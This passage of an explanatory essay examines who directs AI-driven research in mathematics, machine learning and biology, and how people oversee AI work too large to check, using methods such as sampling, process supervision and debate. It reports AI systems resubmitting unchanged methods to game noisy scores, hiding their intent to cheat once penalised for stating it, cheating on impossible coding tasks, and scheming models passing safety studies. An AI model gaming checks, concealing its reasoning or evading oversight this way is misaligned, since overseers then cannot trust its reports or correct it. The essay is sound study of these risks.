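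OpenAI's other results look more like evidence that expert direction is unnecessary. In May 2026, the company announced that a language model had settled the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

For example, n points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid with a well-chosen spacing gives more, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, arrangements of as many points as you like exceed this bound.

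Specialists may have found the problem hard partly because most of them expected the conjecture to be true. A director who expects that will ask for a proof, and may stop an agent that spends a week looking for a counterexample. Less direction could help in such cases, although one success isn't enough to tell how often.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents 722 manuscripts, all from the unreleased model behind the company's Navier–Stokes work. Specialists probably did not steer each one as closely as Liu and colleagues steered AIM. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

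These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted and how people selected them. A mathematician who picks 1,000 problems that seem within reach has already directed the work before the model starts. The European Mathematical Society also objects that the model behind the September result isn't generally available. Outsiders therefore can't run the most useful experiment, which would be to give it the same problems with better or worse directions.

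### Who made which decision?

The table compares the better-documented projects on the four decisions. It omits OpenAI's results because the accounts of them leave too much unclear.

| Project | Which problem? | Which route? | Is progress real? | Accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Specialists | Specialists, with one key step from AIM | Specialists | Specialists |
| AlphaEvolve study | Mathematicians | AlphaEvolve, using scores that people revised | Mathematicians | Mathematicians |
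| First Proof (Aletheia) | Mathematicians | AI | AI | Outside experts |
| Two thirds of the zeros | A non-mathematician | AI | AI | Mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis | A specialist | The specialist at first, then mostly AI | Unclear | The specialist, relying on Lean |

People chose the problem every time, but choosing didn't always take much skill. Anyone can pick the Riemann hypothesis from a list of famous problems. The AlphaEvolve users had a harder job because they had to turn their own questions into something a program could score.

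The second column varies the most. AI systems chose the route in First Proof and in Sumner's session, so a specialist isn't always necessary for that decision. In the homogenization project, specialists chose most of the route, but they had much weaker models. In the Riemann hypothesis work, a specialist seems to have chosen the setting that made the rest possible, though his own account is our only evidence.

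We can't tell from this how often each arrangement works, because people report successes more often than failures. Suppose companies make 1,000 attempts without expert direction and 1% succeed, while specialists direct 20 attempts and 25% succeed. Newspapers will report ten successes without expert direction and five with it, even though the attempts directed by specialists were 25 times as likely to succeed. The reverse could also happen if specialists publish every success and companies keep most of theirs private.

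First Proof avoids this better than the other projects because its mathematicians published a fixed list of ten questions, so everyone could see which ones Aletheia failed to answer. A second test like it could give half the questions to specialists working with an AI system and the other half to non-specialists using the same system. New teams could then repeat the test with the halves swapped.

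## What happens in fields where results cannot be proved?

Mathematicians could decide whether the First Proof answers were correct by reading them. Reading isn't enough in an experimental field, because a report can accurately describe everything the researchers did and still draw the wrong conclusion. This makes experimental work harder to check, and often harder to divide between people and AI systems.

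### Noise, design and importance

Measurements are noisy, so an experiment can fail to show an effect even when the idea behind it is right. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and you test it with a small experiment that detects a real effect only 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. If you see no effect, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95), or 42%. A researcher who drops every idea that fails one such test will throw away 70% of her good ideas. With a larger experiment that detects real effects 90% of the time, seeing no effect would lower the chance that the idea is right to about 10%.

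A larger experiment doesn't help if the design is wrong. Suppose two technicians share a drug test. One grows the treated cells on Monday and the other grows the untreated cells on Tuesday. The treated cells grow 20% more slowly, and counting them again gives the same answer. But the incubator was colder on Monday. Both technicians did their subtasks correctly, and the fault is in how the work was divided. The theorem about odd squares could have a similar gap between its lemmas, but anyone could find it by comparing the statements. To find the fault in the drug test, somebody has to think of the incubator, which neither technician's report mentions.

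A finding can also be true but unimportant. Sumner didn't have to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis mattered because everyone already agreed that it did, but there is no such agreement about most experiments.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when these problems combine, automated research on AI alignment could look compelling and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, and developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe.

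### Two research questions, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's authors wrote out a central question without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

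The first question was whether you can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The second was about models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and users may not learn the right answers until much later. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

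Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing credits. They could have their drafts reviewed by a sub-agent that saw only the paper and by three outside AI tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

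The authors rejected both papers, and their main objections were about judgement. On a scale from 1 to 6, the traits paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1.

- **Data.** The traits agent seemed to have picked its main traits by hand, and it trained on small datasets without justifying their size or coverage. The reviewer also thought one of its measures might be circular.
- **Reasoning.** The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
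- **Writing.** Both reviewers had trouble telling what mattered. One said the hedging often hid what the agent had actually done.

According to the logs, the traits agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea and tested it on too little data, so it tended to discard its best ideas first.

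The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews included many of the same objections that the human experts raised. But the AI reviews listed the fatal objections alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

### Which decisions went wrong?

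The papers' authors had already chosen the problems. The agents' first approaches were reasonable, and the authors said these resembled their own early ideas. The agents then misjudged whether they were making progress. They treated weak tests as proof that an idea had failed, and a collection of such failures as a finding. These mistakes also led them to choose poor approaches later, because they kept working on what was left instead of starting again.

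The agents' decisions about accepting the result were less clearly wrong. In their own reviews, they mostly chose "weak reject", which was too lenient but correctly favored rejection. The task required a paper, so an agent couldn't simply report that it had failed.

A non-expert might also have helped, since anyone could have noticed the repeated rejections and the unspent money and told the agent to try something else. Sumner's messages weren't much more specific than that. It probably takes more experience to know that a hand-picked dataset would sink the paper and that a dozen other complaints wouldn't. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test either expert or non-expert directors.

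Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first model or its software was to blame for the first run's weaknesses. Whenever the agent stopped early, a program sent it back to work with a new review. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, a clear improvement on the first run's mostly artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no novel contribution. The agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

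Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months on the same questions they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5. Still, the scores were so low that even a slightly kinder reviewer would probably have rejected both papers.

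### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in an experiment where people had already chosen the targets and measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cited earlier under a previous title, describes how agents looked for training methods to correct ten alignment failures in small language models.

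| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
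| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program. All five could see how earlier methods had scored. The program used three to five benchmarks for each failure and calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved on each:

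(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which stopped agents from ignoring the hardest benchmark. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, while one that achieved 30% on all three would score 30%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

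For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

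Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison because the researchers had no chance to see a score and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A single trial run might have fixed some of those.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the highest would still come out about eight points too high. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

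Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a person to choose the direction. But every run began with a survey of published methods, and the agents relied heavily on those methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that built on earlier work. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both used the same basic mechanism of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

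### How much direction was already in the score?

People had settled most of the other three decisions before the agents started. They chose the failures and the benchmarks, and set the rules for what counted as progress and which methods to reject. They also read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark to check that the answer key was right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. The agents' instructions named the benchmarks and gave a hint for improving results on each one. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer using only what the passage said.

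These choices affected the results. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Someone who had picked a single benchmark would have seen the score rise but learned little about whether the model had become safer.

The score also determined which side effects were acceptable. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to distinguish such a drop from chance. A person who cared a lot about how well the models follow instructions might have rejected some of these methods.

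Measurement is only one of the differences from the two NeurIPS questions. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour has time to try many bad ones, whereas some of the traits agent's experiments took hours. Kirgis's reviewers also wanted an original contribution, while Chen's agents could succeed by improving a known method. Even so, the two experiments suggest that the agents were much better at finding ways to make progress once somebody had decided how to recognise it. Wentworth's ignorant client would struggle with that decision, because a bad benchmark's numbers look just as convincing as a good one's.

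### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so people still have to define the tasks.

People also have to help the AI systems. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. That figure counts a small correction the same as a complete change of plan, so it doesn't measure how much expertise people supplied. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed a lot of open-ended work, where success is hardest to judge.

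Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who directs the research, because one sentence can set the direction for a week of coding. More usefully, OpenAI states directly that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

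### Who did what in the laboratory?

A laboratory test can show that a hypothesis is wrong even if reviewers like it. But tests take money and time, so somebody has to decide which hypotheses to test.

Google's Co-Scientist helps with that decision. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how it works.

1. A scientist writes a research goal, with any constraints.
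2. AI agents propose hypotheses and criticise them, using the scientific literature.
3. Other agents compare the hypotheses in a tournament, which gives each one a rating like a chess player's.
4. The system revises promising hypotheses and enters them again. The scientist can add ideas or criticism at any point.

The hypotheses' ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. But AI agents judged the tournament, so a high rating shows that they found the arguments for a hypothesis more convincing, not that it was true.

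Gottweis and colleagues therefore tested some hypotheses in the laboratory, with experts involved each time. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested existing drugs that might work, specialists reviewed them, and laboratory scientists tested candidates on cells. Several drugs and combinations selectively killed cells at doses realistic for patients. This is useful evidence, but many drugs that work on cells fail in people. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably modest claim for such results: the system produced candidates with test-tube support in expert-guided settings.

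Another test used a question from researchers who had already found the answer but hadn't published it. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria in virus-like shells, end up in so many species. Co-Scientist proposed that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. This matched the researchers' finding. The system had no published answer to copy, but the people who posed the question knew that it was worth asking and that it had an answer. Choosing such a question is much harder before you have done the experiments.

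The Virtual Lab gives an AI agent more of the organising. According to Stanford University (2025), a human researcher gives a scientific challenge to an AI "principal investigator", which decides what other agents the project needs. In one project, the challenge was to find proteins that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The AI principal investigator created specialist agents in fields such as immunology and computational biology.

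The agents held team meetings to discuss the plan and individual meetings to do specific tasks, while a person gave high-level feedback. *The Virtual Lab* reports that they designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies. John Pak's laboratory tested the designs, and two looked particularly promising against new variants, according to CZ Biohub. The agents seem to have chosen most of the method, but people chose the target, and the laboratory could measure whether a protein stuck to it.

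A larger test in 2026 used the same kind of measurable goal. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. In a session covering all the targets, 26.7% of one model's designs worked, as did 22.6% of another's. Claude also often improved on the results of earlier design competitions for the same targets.

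A protein designer can use a set of designs even if three quarters of them fail, because laboratory tests show which ones work, whereas a mathematician couldn't use a set of lemmas if three quarters were false and nobody knew which. Twist Bioscience reports in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that it produced and tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. Anthropic chose Twist for the work, and both companies benefit from good publicity, but the result at least doesn't depend on Claude's own assessment of its designs.

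| Project | Who chose the question? | Who filtered the ideas? | Who ran the experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs | Scientists | AI agents, then specialists | Laboratory scientists |
| Virtual Lab's nanobodies | A human researcher | Mostly AI agents, with human feedback | Pak's laboratory |
| Claude's protein binders | People, who set 15 targets | Claude | Outside laboratories |

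### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that it said Claude had led, with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The discovery concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 to examine more closely.

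One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sit beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. Nobody yet knows what it does, and outside scientists have described the finding as preliminary.

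Anthropic's scientists ran the laboratory experiments but said that the agents decided which leads to follow. The agents started with some guidance. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the prompt asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. The scientists also supplied five example enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), but the scientists' report didn't give the precise prompts. Without these, it's hard to tell how much the examples narrowed the search. Five similar enzymes from viruses would narrow it more than five very different ones.

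A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had first come across the enzymes in 2022. His group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing experimental data that Claude later used, but hadn't published this. They had used Claude regularly for the previous three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

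Anthropic denied it, saying that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic claims to have discovered only the pattern beside the enzyme, and acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself.

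In a report carried by The Irish Times, The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. The material supports his account of what he shared, but it doesn't show that the information reached the agents. Mestre found the resemblance striking, though he accepted that coincidences happen and that people in his field do similar work.

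Claude could also have learned about the enzymes from a public document. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering some of them, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. Even if Claude learned about the enzymes this way, it could still have found the repeats without help.

Anthropic's logs would show what the agents searched for and when they noticed the repeats. They might not show why one arrangement looked interesting, since a model can use something from its training without mentioning it. The published record of Sumner's session has the same gap.

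A more direct test would be to rerun the search with a model trained before Mestre's group noticed the repeats, and with five different example enzymes. If the agents picked out the same system, the discovery could be explained without Mestre's unpublished work or the original examples. If they didn't, the reason might be that the older model is worse at biology.

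## How can people oversee work too large to check?

Anthropic's enzyme search involved about 950 agents, and its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Nobody can read that much, so the people in charge must decide what to believe after reading a small part of it. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

### What a random sample can find

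The simplest method is to check some of the pieces at random. Suppose a project has 1,000 pieces and one of them contains a fatal error. An expert who checks 50 pieces has a 5% chance of finding it. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check 950, which hardly saves her any work.

Random checks are much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If 100 of the pieces are wrong, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. So a sample gives a decent estimate of average quality. But if all 50 pieces are correct, the expert can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the whole set is wrong, which still allows for dozens of bad pieces.

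That may be good enough for a batch of protein designs, but not for a proof that depends on every lemma.

### Where an expert's time goes furthest

An expert who knows the field can choose which pieces to check instead of sampling at random. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the error is in the 100 hardest pieces. If her estimate is right, using her 50 checks on those pieces gives her a 40% chance of finding it, eight times the chance with random sampling.

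The statement of the result is usually the best place to start, because Lean can't check what it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Reading the statement may take ten minutes, and if it is wrong, the other 999 pieces don't matter.

The next places to check are the points where parts join, because the worker on each part had no reason to look at them. The hospital director's plan for sepsis failed at these points. The decisive step, which gets past whatever stopped earlier attempts, comes after that. If many good people failed at that step, a new argument that gets through easily deserves suspicion. The coordinator in Sumner's session used its referees this way, giving each a different weak point to attack.

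Under this approach, if an AI system learns which parts reviewers read, training that rewards approval could push errors into the parts they skip. So it makes sense for the expert to save some of her checks for pieces chosen at random, which no system can predict.

### Judging the steps or the result

Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the method is invalid. *Outcome supervision* judges only the result, so it would reward this answer. *Process supervision* judges the steps, so it would reject the crossing-out. Developers use both to train models, and reviewers can use both on finished work.

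Results are often easier to judge than steps, and judging only the result leaves a model free to find a method nobody expected. The sub-agent that proved the one-half result might have lost marks for abandoning its assigned route if its steps had been judged. But judging steps also catches right answers reached by bad reasoning and shows where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained on people's ratings of individual steps with models trained on final answers alone. Each model had to pick the best of 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The model trained on step ratings picked a solution with the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other model. But people had to rate about 800,000 steps to train it.

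Results from 2025 are mixed on whether to check a model's final answers or its reasoning. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers, and its score on a hard high-school competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because models learn to exploit a program that scores them. Two months later, another group asked leading models for full proofs to problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders gave the best model about 25% of the marks and all the others less than 5%, although many of these models did well in competitions that ask only for a number. By November, DeepSeek had trained a model to find faults in whole proofs and used it to train a proof writer, which reportedly scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition.

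Outcome supervision is very effective when only the outcome matters. But a proof consists of its steps, and training a model only on answers provides little incentive for those steps to be correct.

Process supervision can also fail if the model learns to write steps that look good. In March 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which it penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention to.

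### Following one disputed path

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Beth Barnes compared debate with Christiano's trees of workers, in which trained copies do all the subtasks. In a debate, two models each propose an answer, such as a destination for a trip, and then criticise the proposals.

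Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose a claim rests on three subclaims, each of those rests on three more, and so on for eight levels. The bottom level contains 3⁸ = 6,561 claims. The critic picks one subclaim to dispute at each level, so the judge follows eight steps and settles only one claim at the end.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it.

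1. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a piece of library code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version of the library from the one in use.

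The judge now only has to look up a version number.

Whoever did the work could write out a full justification, but it might be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short argument that another AI system can follow, while the version a person can follow has far too many steps for anyone to produce. Debate is supposed to let the systems use the short version to navigate the long one.

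In experiments, debate has helped most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found gains on similar tasks, but mixed results when the judge, also a language model, could see everything the debaters could. When a judge hasn't read a story, debaters can quote the relevant passage, but they can't make up for a lack of years of training in physics that way.

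### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate only works if the critic knows which subclaim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the critic often doesn't. They had tested debates between people on physics questions and found ways to stop several simple tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could say something vague and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved to.

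They found no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. These are arguments with a fatal flaw somewhere, but neither debater can say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
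2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these is false, but the honest debater would need to know something about the factors to say which. If she guesses, her opponent splits that range in two and she faces the same problem again. The judge will almost certainly end up looking at a small range that really does contain no factors.

In this case, she could explain to the judge that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to expose. Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to build one:

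1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that it's true, then repeat with further subclaims.

After enough rounds, a dishonest debater has many plausible subclaims, some of them false, that she can use to defend almost anything. Her opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. The honest arguments in these debates were also long, and one had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

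Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking it at random would probably find a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. So for obfuscated arguments, debate is no better than the random sample at the start of this section.

Their explanation also applies to expertise. A physicist can be rightly confident of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, but a layperson can't check that experience. An argument built from steps the layperson can check may be so long, and so different from the physicist's own thinking, that even she can't reliably find its flaws.

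### Making the critic estimate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, one AI system, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but the critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for them instead of having to find the false one. These include how the truth of one subclaim depends on the others. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. This repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly saying which way a probability is wrong, and earns more when the estimator's error is bigger.

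Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but it also accounts for one of the ten being false, so it rejects the overall claim. The prover now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Whichever subclaim it picks will probably be true, in which case the estimate was off by only ten points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate will usually be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw where neither system can find it.

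The paper proves that the estimator can always do this with limited extra computing compared with the prover. It also proves that an honest prover can win with a true claim, but only under two conditions.

- **The prover knows its own argument.** It must be able to answer every subquestion it raises. A correct hunch isn't enough.
- **The argument is stable.** If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

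For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the conclusion is that most are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if a theorem needs all 1,000 of its lemmas, ρ is 1,000, and a 1% chance of error in each lemma puts no limit on the chance that the proof fails.

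When an argument isn't stable, a dishonest prover still can't expect to win, but an honest one may lose. That is the safer way to fail, though it would rule out some of the arguments people most want help with. Long chains of reasoning where every step matters are common in mathematics, and Lean can check them there, but it can't check one about economics.

The method is also practical only when each claim splits into a few parts, because the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra part. The result is a theorem about idealised players, and nobody has yet shown that training real models this way produces honest provers. The original definition of stability contained a mistake that broke the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

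### When the checkers agree and are wrong

People can also oversee a large piece of work by having many checkers look at it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the programs that checked Alpöge's proof used different methods, so a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in the others.

Language models are much less independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of them in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so they would have matched about 33% of the time by chance. Copies of one model would presumably agree even more often.

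Irving, who helped invent debate, is also one of the four authors of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next model is safe. In particular, they have to estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The argument goes like this:

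1. Nobody can test directly whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much these reveal.
2. People make systematic mistakes in that kind of judgement, so training agents to win people's approval will teach them some of the same mistakes.
3. The agents' remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss, since training removes the ones they catch.
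4. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, as it did with the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Here, the later work might begin only after somebody has deployed a dangerous model.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent saves a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can see the name.

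Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine them. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but share a hidden assumption. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is an even chance the model is scheming. A safe model always passes every study, while a scheming one has a one in three chance of passing each. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten. The chance it is scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another hundred studies with the same assumption would barely change that.

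Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem. Somebody still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting can help if each smaller question is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often it is. They also point out that existing methods such as debate combine the answers by simple logic, while here somebody has to work out how the uncertainties are related. An agent could pick the few most important studies for people to read, but then people have to trust its choice.

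Their argument is persuasive about what could go wrong, but it can't establish how likely that is. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. But Anthropic caught that cheating, so the finding is evidence that models do bad work, not that reviewers miss it. Their worry also applies less to fields where people can safely try things and see what happens.

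### Research with nothing to test it against

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. The first aims to raise a score. The second is ordinary science, where people design experiments and argue about what the results mean. The third, which he calls *conceptual* research, is work that experiments and formal proofs don't help with much. Examples include much of philosophy and predictions about what very advanced AI systems will do.

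In conceptual research, people have to judge an argument mainly by thinking about it, and Carlsmith thinks their record at this is worse than in ordinary science. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research by this definition. It took a great conceptual leap, but other physicists could check the mathematics and test its predictions. One reader of the essay said the two kinds of research differ in how bad ideas get rejected. Geologists who believed in continental drift could keep collecting evidence until the doubters gave in, but philosophers can rarely collect evidence that would settle a dispute.

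Carlsmith mainly proposes starting with work that is easier to check. AI systems could do a lot of experimental research on how models learn, including whether a model trained on problems people can grade also does well on ones they can't. Researchers could also use this research to develop better oversight and better ways to look inside models, then apply these to conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system good enough to do top-level alignment research without first making conceptual breakthroughs that nobody can test. He also expects companies to improve AI systems' conceptual thinking for commercial reasons, because ordinary science needs it too.

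A critic of the essay doubts that the two kinds of work separate neatly. He had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thinks one experiment measured something slightly different: how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it.

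The critic makes a better point about explanations that nobody suggests. If you ask an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea, you can usually check an idea it names, but you can't check an answer that nothing is missing. The question about the liver drug had the same weakness.

### Testing oversight before you need it

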